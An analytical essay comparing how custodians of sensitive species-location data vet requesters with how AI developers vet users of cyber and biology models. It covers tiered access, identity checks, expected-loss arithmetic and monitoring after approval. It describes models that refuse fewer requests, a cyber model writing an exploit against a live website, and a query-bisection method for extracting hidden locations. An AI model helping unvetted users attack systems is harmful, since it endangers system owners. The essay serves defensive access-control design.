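BirdLife Australia's *Data Request Form* (2022) comes closest to a contract. The requester has to give a name, an email address and a signature, and describe the planned use. The form also has a space for an organisation but does not mark it as required. By signing, the requester agrees to use the data only for the stated purpose, keep it secure and not transfer usage rights to anyone else without consent. Anyone who breaks these conditions loses the right to use the data. BirdLife Australia may also blur the locations of sensitive species, depending on the request.

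| Custodian | What the requester supplies | Who decides | Time and price given |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBN Atlas | Purpose, species, datasets, area, years, account email | Each organisation that supplied records | None |
| DEW | Purpose, area, species; usually a signed licence | The department, and for some datasets the owner | About two weeks; from A$119 |
| FinBIF | Work email, purpose, names of everyone who will handle the data | Those responsible for each dataset | None |
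| Symbiota Support Hub | Data needed, planned use | Collection administrators, who can opt out | One to two weeks |
| BirdLife Australia | Name, email, signature, purpose, species, area | The charity | Free, or A$550 for commercial users |

Most of these questions would be necessary even if there were no poachers. A database manager can't extract records without knowing which species and area to search for. Asking about purpose also helps prevent honest mistakes. In a 2006 GBIF survey, some institutions said they couldn't promise their data was fit for a project they knew nothing about. Museum records are often patchy, and a scientist who treats them as a complete survey may conclude that a species is missing from places where nobody has looked.

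A thief could answer the question about purpose with a plausible lie. To catch it, someone would have to check that the project exists, for example by calling the university or looking up an ethics approval. None of the five procedures guarantees such a check, though a conscientious curator may well make one. A work email address is better evidence because an employer had to issue it. It shows where someone works, which helps to screen out outsiders but not an employee who privately collects orchids.

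The signature gives the custodian a named person to hold responsible if someone traces a leak, though it can't show that the requester is honest. An invoice helps a little too, since paying it usually leaves a record of who paid.

DEW and the Symbiota Support Hub tell requesters how long they may wait, but none of the five documents shows how often custodians refuse. The best available indication is what institutions told GBIF they would be willing to do, which is weaker evidence than a count of decisions. The Australian service already tracks every request, so the Atlas could publish the numbers of approvals, refusals and unanswered requests without naming anyone or revealing a site. Researchers could then see whether the same sort of request succeeds in one state and fails in another.

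Abuse would be harder to count, because a custodian who emails a spreadsheet cannot see what the recipient does with it. The couple arrested at the Knersvlakte carried journal articles and material from websites, which suggests that they could find much of what they needed without deceiving a custodian. That is some reassurance about the request procedures, although a thief who had lied on a request form might never have been noticed.

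### Journals and data repositories

Scientific journals have a stronger reason than databases to want exact data made public, because other scientists need it to check a paper's results. Jenkins, Beckerman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution*, proposed that journals refuse to publish a study unless its authors release all the data and code needed to repeat the analysis. They would not accept password protection, even if the password were free, partly because it hinders software that collects data automatically.

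They made a narrow exception for endangered species. Being on the Red List would not be enough to qualify, because a threatened species is not always a sensitive one. An exception might be justified where the threat is poaching, collecting or harassment, but they thought authors could avoid harm in most such cases by publishing less precise locations.

They also suggested removing the locations while keeping the data the analysis needs. A study of how temperature affects 50 species of beetle may need the temperature at each site, but not the site's coordinates or even the species' names. Anyone could then rerun the statistics without learning where the beetles live.

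Dryad is an online archive where scientists deposit the data behind their papers, and everything in it is public. In 2018 one of its curators, Shavon Stewart, advised depositors to mask the last few decimal places of a sensitive species' coordinates or remove the coordinates altogether. Her example was a dataset on breeding sites of the lesser kestrel, a small falcon, in which the researchers had modified the locations. A fully public archive can't hold the exact locations without publishing them, so researchers have to keep them and answer requests themselves.

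Fong and Qiao argued for this arrangement in a 2010 paper in *Zootaxa*, a journal of animal classification, on new localities of endangered Chinese turtles from museum specimens. According to GBIF's guide, they considered the locations valuable to researchers but thought that making them public would put the turtles in too much danger.

These restrictions depend on someone remembering to withhold the location. iDigBio, an American organisation that pools museum records, accepts data as it arrives and does not try to hide sensitive parts. If a museum forgets to obscure a cactus's location, a collector can find it there without making a request.

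### An elephant paper's data statement

*Despite Potential Risks African Elephants Do Not Always Avoid Mountaineering* (Teixeira, van der Westhuizen and Shrader, 2025), a study of how steep a slope elephants will use, is a good example of how a paper can restrict its data. The researchers fitted satellite collars to 27 elephants from separate herds in South Africa's Ithala Game Reserve and analysed 23,837 positions recorded over eight and a half years. About a third of the positions were on slopes steeper than 15 degrees, which earlier studies had suggested elephants avoid.

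According to a short statement near the end, publishing the positions would show poachers where the elephants prefer to be. Anyone who wants the data must ask van der Westhuizen, and approval depends on signing a data sharing agreement with Ezemvelo KZN Wildlife, the conservation organisation where he works. An agreement with an organisation is safer than an informal promise to an author, because the organisation will probably still exist after the author changes jobs. But van der Westhuizen is the only contact listed in the statement.

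It also omits which purposes would qualify, who decides and how long a decision takes. For studies involving people, Jenkins and colleagues ask for such details, including how to apply, the conditions of access and any committee in charge. They also point to established archives that control access to human genetic data. Their advice on endangered species includes no equivalent archive or committee, although a study of a heavily poached animal could use both.

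Their suggestion about removing locations could also work for the elephant study. The study's main statistical model relates the slope at each position to the habitat, the season, the type of herd, the individual elephant and a number that accounts for the slopes at neighbouring positions. With a table of those values, a sceptical reader could rerun the model without knowing the locations, but couldn't check every step. For 5,108 positions close to a road or river, for instance, the researchers assumed that the elephant was walking along it and substituted the slope of the road or riverbank. Checking those substitutions would require the original coordinates.

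The table could also reveal roughly where an elephant had been. The reserve covers 291 square kilometres, and a slope given to several decimal places might match only a few spots on a detailed elevation map, which the habitat could narrow down further. Rounding the slopes to the nearest degree would make locations much harder to work out and should hardly affect the results, since the averages for different habitats differed by up to 9.7 degrees.

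### Who counts as a bona fide user

Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who a user is, from authorisation, which determines what that user may see. A password can show with reasonable confidence that the person logging in owns a particular university account, but it cannot show whether the account's owner should receive the location of a rare cactus.

The experts GBIF consulted found authorisation the hard part, and in 2007 they suggested a further workshop on how to recognise a bona fide user. The report from that year compared separating responsible groups from irresponsible ones to knowing "who the criminals are in our society". In 2020, GBIF's guide still called this "a difficult issue" to explore over time, and declined to recommend a method.

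Many custodians decide who can have exact locations by where the person works. In GBIF's survey, over 80 per cent of institutions were prepared to give every category of data to government agencies, universities and research organisations. About 60 per cent would give it to other non-governmental organisations, and between 25 and 50 per cent to commercial consultants and the public, with protections such as a password. Most wanted a data agreement first, or at least some way to identify bona fide users, and only 5 per cent would supply nothing.

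An employer is a rough guide to a person's intentions. An ecologist who leaves a university for a consultancy is no more likely to steal orchids than before, but many institutions would have been less willing to help them. This reluctance may harm the species, because consultants often assess sites where somebody wants to build. If the consultant can't learn that a rare plant grows on the site, the developer may destroy it by accident.

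A few institutions used stricter methods. One would release data only to people who had contributed data themselves and whose professional qualifications it had checked. This favours people with something to lose, but it shuts out newcomers with good projects. Another sent sensitive data to no one, but let visitors read the specimen labels at the collection. It admitted that this policy might restrict some science, but thought that "better than lose some species". The policy made access harder for thieves, who would have had to travel there and face the staff, but also for honest students on other continents.

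Some institutions hoped GBIF would vet users on behalf of all of them, while others refused to let anyone else vet a request. Central vetting would save work and make the treatment of requesters more consistent. But the people who know a species best are the most likely to notice when a request makes no sense, such as a supposed climate study that needs locations for only the six most valuable orchids in a district.

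### Why light checks have been tolerable

The community's small size is probably part of the explanation. A herbarium curator who receives a request about a rare group of plants may know the applicant or the applicant's supervisor. The sensitive-data policy on the Australian Department of Agriculture's website attributes successful sharing partly to trust and "the credibility of the participating organisations". Organisations with a reputation to protect expect to need data again, so they have a reason to keep a custodian's trust. An AI company that takes applications from around the world will know few of the applicants, so it needs another way to decide whom to trust.

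Thieves also have easier ways to find sites than applying for the data. Traffickers in South African succulents have found sites from social media posts and citizen-science records, without giving a custodian their names. A form needs to be only somewhat more trouble than those methods to deter most thieves. If those sources were no longer available, more thieves might apply, and custodians would have to use the forms to screen them out, which they have seldom had to do.

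Custodians have to weigh the time a background check takes against what it protects. Suppose a custodian receives 300 requests a year, one of them from a thief, and a thorough check takes two hours and catches half of all thieves. Checking every request takes 600 hours a year. If the thief's file would have revealed three sites, the checks save an average of 1.5 sites a year, at 400 hours each. That is hard for a small museum to justify, and the same hours might do more good spent guarding the plants. If the file would have revealed 200 sites, the checks save an average of 100 a year, at six hours each.

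One bad approval therefore does limited harm only if the request itself is limited. A consultant who asks about one valley receives a handful of locations, so a dishonest one could damage only those sites. But South Australia's procedure lets a client ask for all threatened plants and animals within an area, and Britain's form accepts a request for all sensitive species. Finland's system accepts up to ten requests a day, each for up to two million observations, a size limit set for technical reasons.

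None of the five procedures explicitly ties stricter checks to larger requests. The Symbiota Support Hub comes closest, since it normally supplies a single export and requires a strong justification for continuing access. Custodians could match checks to the size of a request with little extra work by keeping the short form for requests for a few records and reserving telephone calls and references for requests for hundreds of sites.

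## Verifying people who ask for a dangerous capability

Giving the wrong person an AI model for breaking into computers could do far more harm than a herbarium's mistaken approval, which may lead to the loss of a few orchids. An AI company is also unlikely to know the applicant's supervisor. OpenAI therefore demands more proof than the custodians of species data do, while Anthropic began by admitting very few users.

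### OpenAI's checks on cyber defenders

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. Approved users get models that refuse fewer requests, and the models stay on OpenAI's computers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for people who test defences by attacking them, and it includes models specially trained to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

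Individuals can apply only for Blue. Before they can start the identity check, OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a hardware security key, a small device they need for logging in. A passkey saved on a phone does not count, because the login secret must never leave the physical key. Users who later switch off the extra account security can lose their approval and have to pass the identity check again.

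OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how organisations apply for access. An organisation fills in a form, and a company called Persona carries out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a bank's identity check. OpenAI then checks the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether to grant it Blue, Red or both. The organisation's administrators choose which staff get access. For Red, those staff must log in through their employer's system, so an employee who leaves should lose access along with their work account.

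OpenAI decides whether to grant access based on identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion concerns the benefits of release, not the applicant's honesty, and GBIF's questions for custodians don't cover those benefits.

Blue unlocks much less than Red. In August, OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the public safeguards and 2 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95 per cent. Blue removed the filters around the general model but not the refusals trained into it. Blue helps with security work that is more routine, but the most dangerous help requires Red, so the checks on organisations matter more than those on individuals.

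In November, OpenAI added a third level for a new model, GPT-6 Cyber. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. Red customers need separate approval for this model, and by default it accepts programmed requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. OpenAI has also added identity and account-security requirements, and more frequent check-ins with the company when someone makes a high-risk request, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

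### OpenAI's checks on biologists

OpenAI has a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-sciences research. The first customers, in April 2026, included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the trial period, sets three criteria for organisations. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have a named person accountable for safety, and ways to report misconduct and prevent misuse by insiders. It must also give access only to staff with an approved need, and protect their accounts. The applicant certifies that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, then shows a government ID and gives basic details of the business.

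The trial ended in September, when OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier requires a further review and includes the newest model. Any member of an organisation who is authorised to represent it can apply, but a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can use the model.

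The ID check on the trial form applied to the person who submitted it. The organisation decides which of its scientists use the model, so OpenAI relies on a drug company's personnel department to establish who they are.

### Anthropic's short list and access for defenders

Axios reported that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations in April, while OpenAI was adding access tiers to reach more defenders. A company can look into 40 organisations one by one, and it probably knows most of them already. Anthropic has since begun accepting applications for access to the Mythos line. Shao reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, but does not say how Anthropic vets them. Google's similar scheme, Fairwind, offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails.

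All three companies practise differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders better tools than attackers can get. How selective a developer should be depends on how capable the model is. If it is hardly better than free alternatives, the developer can promote it to everyone who defends a network, but if it could do the work of a government's best hackers, only a handful of users may be safe enough to have access.

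Choosing defenders means judging how many people depend on an applicant's work and how well the applicant can protect its access. The maker of a popular browser does well on both. A rural water company may be vital to its customers but have such poor security that an intruder could take over its account. It may be safer for a security firm to use the model on the water company's behalf. OpenAI lets approved partners build its models into services for their clients, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. The drawback is that OpenAI may know very little about the clients, even if it knows the partner well.

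| Scheme | What the developer checks | Who checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Identity, age, paid plan, hardware key | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Blue, organisations | The business, its planned use and its suitability | Persona, then OpenAI | The same |
| Daybreak Red | The same, with separate approval | Persona, then OpenAI | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6 Cyber |
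| GPT-6 Cyber | Further approval, registered network addresses | OpenAI | The strongest cyber model |
| GPT-Rosalind | The organisation, its research and intended use | OpenAI; an owner or administrator accepts the terms | Discovery or Research models |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 40 selected organisations | Anthropic | A model Anthropic thought too dangerous for wide release |

### NTI's framework for biological tools

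OpenAI publishes its requirements but not its reasons for matching a given check to a given danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a way to match checks to dangers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is for developers of models trained on biological data, such as protein-design models. Carter and Butchello consulted biosecurity experts and people who had built or funded such tools.

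The developer first gives the tool a risk level from 1 to 4. Carter and Butchello list ways that someone could misuse eight kinds of tool. For example, a model that predicts a pathogen's properties might reveal what would make the pathogen more virulent. The level can rise if the tool was trained on new laboratory data that nobody else has, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms. A full assessment would need biosecurity experts, but many developers can't get them, so they can use the list of misuses instead.

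Next, the developer decides whether to give users the whole model or hosted access. The two decisions together determine who may have it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Trained on varied genetic or protein sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
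| 3 | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Those with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Those with a specific project that needs it | Those with a reason to use it |

From level 2 onwards, a developer who hosts the tool can relax the checks by one step. Carter and Butchello justify this on the grounds that a host keeps control over the tool. A custodian who emails a spreadsheet has no such control, and by this logic should check requesters more strictly than a host would.

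To verify that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer runs an automated check of an email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. A user who must also give a reason for access has to prove their identity more firmly, through a call or a government ID, and show that they belong to the scientific community, perhaps with publications. If access is for a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents or evidence of the institution's oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

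The last step is to set terms for sharing. People who receive a level 2 model may pass it only to other legitimate users, and those who receive a level 3 or 4 model may not pass it on at all.

Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that make DNA to order. For dangerous sequences, those companies often go further than level 4 and ask for a biosafety officer's signature. The stricter check is reasonable because a DNA company's customer receives physical material, while a model's user receives a design that someone still has to make. A malicious user might therefore have to get past the DNA company too, but that barrier is weaker if the model can help defeat it. Carter and Butchello mention a study in *Science* that tested whether AI tools could disguise sequences from the companies' screening. Microsoft put some of the study's data and tools behind tiered access.

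Many of the checks are alternatives, and Carter and Butchello stress that none is compulsory. At level 3, one developer could inspect a passport and a list of publications, and another could accept a video call and "a reasonable explanation". Both would be following the framework, but one would be easier to fool than the other.

### Four questions in one request

A curator who recognises the name on a request form can judge, almost without noticing, whether the applicant is the person named, belongs to the stated institution, has a legitimate purpose and will keep to it. An AI company that doesn't know the applicant has to find separate evidence for each of these.

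| Question | Evidence | Faked | Borrowed | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the person named? | Government ID matched to a face; a video call | A forged document or altered image | A real person applies on someone else's behalf | Someone else's papers |
| Do they belong to the institution? | Work email; business check; confirmation by an administrator | A company set up for the purpose | A former member's account that still works | A hacked staff account |
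| Is the purpose legitimate? | Project plan; grant; a colleague who knows the work | An invented project | A real project used as cover | Another team's proposal |
| Will they keep to it? | Signed promise; past conduct; supervision | An insincere promise | A respected supervisor's reputation | An honest user's login |

Identity is the easiest of the four to check. In a separate procedure for organisations that build software on its models, OpenAI compares the photograph on a government-issued document with a selfie, and it rejects scans and screenshots. This links the account to a person only on the day of the check. A hardware key makes it harder for anyone else to log in later, though the user can still lend the key or leave a computer unlocked.

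A person's name reveals little about what they intend. The Spanish couple caught with stolen succulents in South Africa presumably had valid passports. The main benefit of an ID check is that misuse can be traced to a named person, which should deter people who are afraid of getting caught.

Evidence about an applicant's institution varies more in quality. A business check shows that a company exists, but a patient criminal can register one. Confirmation from an administrator is better, as long as the developer finds the administrator independently instead of using the contact details on the form, because a dishonest applicant would then need an accomplice.

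Purpose is hardest to judge in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do the same work. OpenAI allows approved users to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The best evidence of a legitimate purpose would be the owner's written permission, which an AI developer could ask to see for the riskiest work. In biology, a grant is useful because somebody else has already examined the project, though it doesn't show what the grant holder does outside that project.

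The fourth question is about the future, so it can't be answered from documents. Past conduct is the best guide, but an honest employee may later need money, be threatened or fall out with an employer, and an honest user's account may be stolen. A developer can find out about any of this only by continuing to check after approval.

### The cost of a wrong approval

A simple formula shows how strict the checks need to be:

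expected loss = N × m × f × s × H

N is the number of applicants, and m is the share who are malicious. Of the malicious applicants, f is the share who pass the checks, s is the chance that one who passes then causes harm, and H is the size of that harm.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 1 per cent of them are malicious, and the checks let through 10 per cent of those. Ten malicious people apply and one gets approved. If that person has a 20 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $200,000.

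Now suppose the damage would be $1 billion, 1,000 times as much. To keep the expected loss at $200,000 through better checks alone, f would have to fall from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The developer could approve at most one malicious person per million applicants.

It would be hard to show that a set of checks was that good. If testers posed as malicious applicants 300 times and failed every time, the developer could be 95 per cent confident only that f was below about 1 per cent. Showing that f was below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

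Adding more checks has a limited effect because the checks aren't independent. If they were, four checks that each let through 10 per cent of malicious applicants would together let through only 0.01 per cent. But a malicious applicant who works at a real laboratory and has a real grant passes every check. If one malicious applicant in 20 is such an insider, f can't fall below 5 per cent, however many documents the developer collects.

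The rest of the reduction has to come from the other terms. Here is one invented way to make up the factor of 1,000.

| Term | Before | After | Reduction | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 2 times | Send people who don't need the strongest model to a weaker one |
| m, share malicious | 1% | 0.2% | 5 times | Deter them with ID checks and employers who answer for their staff |
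| f, share of those who pass | 10% | 5% | 2 times | Better checks before approval |
| s, chance misuse succeeds | 20% | 2% | 10 times | Watch use and suspend accounts quickly |
| H, harm | $1 billion | $200 million | 5 times | Approve each user for particular tasks only |

Checks before approval directly account for only a factor of two in the reduction. The largest reduction comes from monitoring what people do after approval. The terms also affect each other. If ID checks mostly deter outsiders, insiders will make up a larger share of the remaining malicious applicants, and f will rise again.

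N should be the number of people, not organisations. If each of the 40 organisations on Anthropic's list gave Mythos Preview to 50 employees, the model would have 2,000 users, more than the number of applicants in the example. A short list of organisations reduces risk only if they choose and supervise their staff well.

### What the species-data procedure would need

A developer could keep one part of the species-data procedure unchanged by having someone who knows the subject read each request and spot any that make no sense. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also wanted a human to judge applicants' evidence, but in order to treat unusual applicants fairly.

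Access to a dangerous capability should require proof of identity, not just the light checks that custodians of species-location data make. For hosted access, users should have to prove their identity at each login as well as when they apply, because someone who steals an approved account gets the same access as someone who lies successfully on an application.

An institution should also take responsibility for its users by naming someone accountable, choosing who gets access, removing people who leave and reporting misuse. It needs to face a penalty for failing to do this, such as losing access for all its staff. Otherwise it will have little reason to scrutinize a productive employee.

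Approval should expire. If 15 per cent of approved users changed jobs each year, then after two years about 28 per cent would no longer work where they did when the developer approved them. OpenAI's rule that individuals can lose access when their account security lapses is a useful start, but someone who has been fired can still secure their account with a hardware key. Before renewing approval each year, the developer could ask the institution to confirm each person's job and project. A change of employer or a much more capable model could trigger an earlier renewal.

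The biggest addition is checking how people use the capability as well as who they are. OpenAI closely monitors organisations that have Daybreak Red, according to CyberScoop. Toh and Jain propose tightening identity checks and usage controls as capability rises, and reserving the most capable systems for vetted organisations. A developer that hosts its model can compare a user's requests with the project they described. If a team approved to test its own bank's security starts asking about a hospital's network, the developer can spot possible misuse that an application form could not have revealed.

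### Who gets shut out

One objection to these checks is that they favour people with well-known employers. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. The first companies OpenAI named as joining its cyber programme, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. These companies are easy to verify and many people depend on them, but they can also afford their own large security teams.

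Independent researchers have fewer options. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as an exception. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. People without access may struggle to do ordinary defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were refusing requests from many defenders in August.

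Even fairly accurate checks refuse mostly honest people. In the invented example, 990 of the 1,000 applicants are honest. If the checks stop nine of the ten malicious applicants but refuse 10 per cent of the honest ones, they refuse 99 honest people, and 11 of every 12 refusals are mistakes. If the mistakes fall mainly on applicants from poor countries, the average error rate will understate how often the checks wrongly refuse those applicants.

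Refused applicants may not learn why. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing Blue access after more than a month and then failing a second verification. This account is unconfirmed, but OpenAI acknowledges that it removed some individuals' access after correcting a fault in its verification process. OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals at the time. It now lets some people try again, but its support staff still can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

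Monitoring also has drawbacks for users. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members feared that the company would train models on their work and compete with them. Fouad Matin, the company's safety lead, later told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

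The most common reply to the objection is to offer funding. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for cyber defence in February and $1 billion by September. In October, OpenAI announced sponsored GPT-Rosalind access for academic laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Credits help people who can't pay, but they don't help people who can't get approval, and the academic offer covers only universities in the United States.

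Carter and Butchello's better reply is that hosting can widen access. A laboratory without the computers or specialists to run a large model gains little from downloading it, so an open release can exclude people too. A hosted tool takes less equipment and expertise to use, and their framework also requires lighter checks for hosted access.

Suppose a virologist works at a two-year-old institute in Uganda that few people abroad have heard of. For a hosted level 3 tool, she would need a working email address or phone number and some evidence that the institute exists and has a legitimate interest in biology. The institute's website might be enough evidence. For a hosted level 4 tool, she would also have to prove her identity and show that she belongs to the scientific community. If she had no publications, the developer could accept a reasonable explanation.

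That flexibility would help a convincing liar as much as it helps her. A developer could reduce the danger by starting her with a small allowance of requests on a narrow range of tasks, then expanding it as her work confirms what she said. She could begin immediately, while a liar would have to do months of plausible research before getting anything dangerous.

Independent security researchers can offer their public record as evidence instead. Software makers often credit people who report flaws, so an experienced researcher may have a record that would take an impostor years to build. OpenAI already looks for a record of finding and fixing flaws when it awards grants to teams. It could accept the same evidence from individuals who want Daybreak Red, and require a hardware key and close monitoring in place of an employer.

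## Custody of the restricted material after approval

A data custodian usually emails an approved requester a file and has no further control over it, while an AI developer usually keeps the model on its own computers and answers the user's requests. Less commonly, a custodian lets users examine records in a secure workspace without downloading them, or a developer gives the user a model's weights.

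| Arrangement | What leaves the custodian | What the custodian can see afterwards | Can the custodian withdraw access? | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy of species records | A file of exact locations | Nothing, unless the recipient reports it | No; the licence can end, but the file remains | The sites in the file, for as long as the species stays there |
| Secure workspace | Whatever users read on the screen, plus any results they may take away | Logins and queries | Yes, for anything the user hasn't yet seen | The sites one user looked up, or every site if an intruder gets into the store |
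| Hosted model | The model's answers | Requests and answers, unless the customer insists that nobody keep them | Yes, but not for answers already given | Misuse until the developer notices it |
| Delivered weights | The whole model | Nothing | No | Unlimited use by anyone who gets a copy |

### Licences and what they can enforce

Chapman's guide requires recipients to keep exact data confidential but doesn't explain how to write a licence, because the law varies between countries. Chapman also reports that Australia's environment department requires custodians to keep and safeguard an unaltered original, so that recipients' mistakes don't get into the master record.

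NatureServe Canada's *Data and Information Security Procedures Template* (2022) provides model rules for organisations that hold Canadian records of species and ecosystems. Under these rules, two organisations that regularly exchange records sign a data agreement, while a client who needs one-time or temporary access gets a data licence. A confidentiality agreement, used alone or with either document, governs how the client may use and share the data.

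Before releasing any data, the organisation's staff consider whether blurred locations would meet the client's needs. If not, they limit the file to the species, area and details that the project requires. A consultant assessing a pipeline, for example, would get records along the route and not for the whole province. This is the most dependable rule in the template because even a careless or dishonest client cannot leak sites that were never in the file.

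The other rules depend on the client's cooperation. The organisation may set a date when permission ends and require the client to destroy its copy. It must explain any limits on showing the data in reports and maps, since a consultant could otherwise unintentionally reveal a nest's location in a published planning document. It also keeps a searchable record of who received which data, who was refused and when each licence expires.

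In an emergency, the organisation can release data first and complete the paperwork later. If a wildfire were approaching the only known colony of a rare butterfly, staff could tell the fire crew where the colony was and have them sign the agreements afterwards. Only people with an immediate need would get the location.

Custodians cannot easily check that a client has destroyed a file. The client may forget a copy in an old email or deliberately keep one. The usual penalty for breaking a licence is losing the right to use the data, which matters to an ecologist who will need more data next year but hardly at all to a thief who already has the coordinates.

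How long a leaked location remains useful depends on the species. Chapman suggests that herbaria may restrict their records more than mammal or insect collections do because plants don't move. Princess parrots wander across the desert, so a trapper would gain little from last year's sighting. Animals that return to the same place are nearly as exposed as plants, and the institutions GBIF surveyed considered bat roosts and falcon nests sensitive.

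A custodian could mark each copy to trace leaks. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planting decoy records in restricted pathogen data to reveal misuse if someone accesses them. A species custodian could similarly add one invented orchid site to each client's file and watch for visitors. But an honest ecologist would treat the invented site as real, and the custodian couldn't warn honest clients without also warning thieves. Custodians who objected to random coordinates would probably object to this too.

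### A workspace without downloads

The password-protected environment for Australia's restricted species records is an alternative to sending files. It came from the same project as the national request service. ARDC reports that EcoCommons, a project partner, led the work and has built the environment into its own platform.

The workspace makes it much harder to take 10,000 records, but it does little to protect a single site, because a user who can see an orchid's coordinates on the screen can write them down.

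Hiding the coordinates would not solve this if users could still ask detailed questions. Suppose the workspace only tells users whether a chosen area contains the orchid. A thief starts with the public 0.1-degree cell, which covers 107 square kilometres in the South Australian example, and asks about one half of it. The thief then divides whichever half contains the orchid, and continues in the same way. Each answer halves the area, so 14 questions reduce it to a patch about 80 metres across:

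107 sq km ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.0065 sq km

Even if the custodian refused questions about small areas, the thief could narrow down a location by asking about one large square after another, each shifted slightly across the map, and noting where the answer changed from yes to no. To stop this, the custodian has to limit the number of questions or examine them as a series.

Medical researchers study patient records in a stricter kind of workspace called a trusted research environment. Approved researchers send their code to the data, the code runs on isolated computers, and only checked results can leave. Bloomfield and colleagues give OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States as examples. Some of these environments publish a log of every job researchers run on real data.

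Ecologists could work the same way, running a statistical model on exact coordinates inside the workspace and taking away only a map of suitable habitat. Someone would have to check that the map wasn't detailed enough to reveal the site, and a small museum may not have the staff time for that.

A shared workspace is also a more attractive target than the national request service, which holds no data. An intruder who broke into a workspace used by every state might find every parrot site in the country.

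### Why approval settles less for a model

A dataset has fixed contents, so a custodian who approves a file of 12 orchid sites has decided exactly what to disclose, and a dishonest recipient can rob at most 12 sites. But a model produces a new answer to each question, so a developer who approves a security tester in March can't know what the tester will ask for in June. The developer therefore has to keep checking how the tester uses the model.

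OpenAI keeps some restrictions in place after approval. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said that OpenAI's safeguards would still block approved defenders from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems. When the programme began in February, OpenAI also announced automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity.

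Under the current Daybreak rules, approval covers only a named organisation, workspace or project, and the extra capabilities stay off until an administrator enables them. OpenAI says ordinary approved users may not resell access, relay outsiders' requests or build Daybreak into a product for customers. These rules serve the same purpose as a ban on sharing a species file, but OpenAI is more likely to notice when someone breaks them.

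Monitoring can start with fairly crude signs. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even counting a user's requests could reveal unusual behaviour, and the developer could then verify heavy users again. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for logins from unexpected countries and for large downloads shortly before someone leaves a job. These two signs can be checked without reading the content, but they would raise false alarms, since honest researchers also travel and finish projects before they leave.

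Content matters more when attackers and defenders behave alike. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asked for an exploit to be tested against a live website. GPT-5.5 with the ordinary trusted-access safeguards offered defensive help instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack. The request did not show who owned the website. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission.

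A developer could ask testers to register their targets in advance. A tester could prove control of a website, for example, by placing a code from the developer on it. The developer could then block attacks on unregistered addresses. But even if the developer hosts the model, someone could copy an exploit from its answers and run it on another computer, where the developer couldn't block it.

A working exploit is a file, and the user can copy, lose or sell it as easily as a spreadsheet of orchid sites. Closing the user's account only prevents them from getting another exploit. Hosted access therefore replaces one large disclosure with many small ones, and the species-data rules are useful for each. For example, a tester could agree to share an exploit only with the affected system's owner and the software's maker, and to delete it once they have fixed the flaw.

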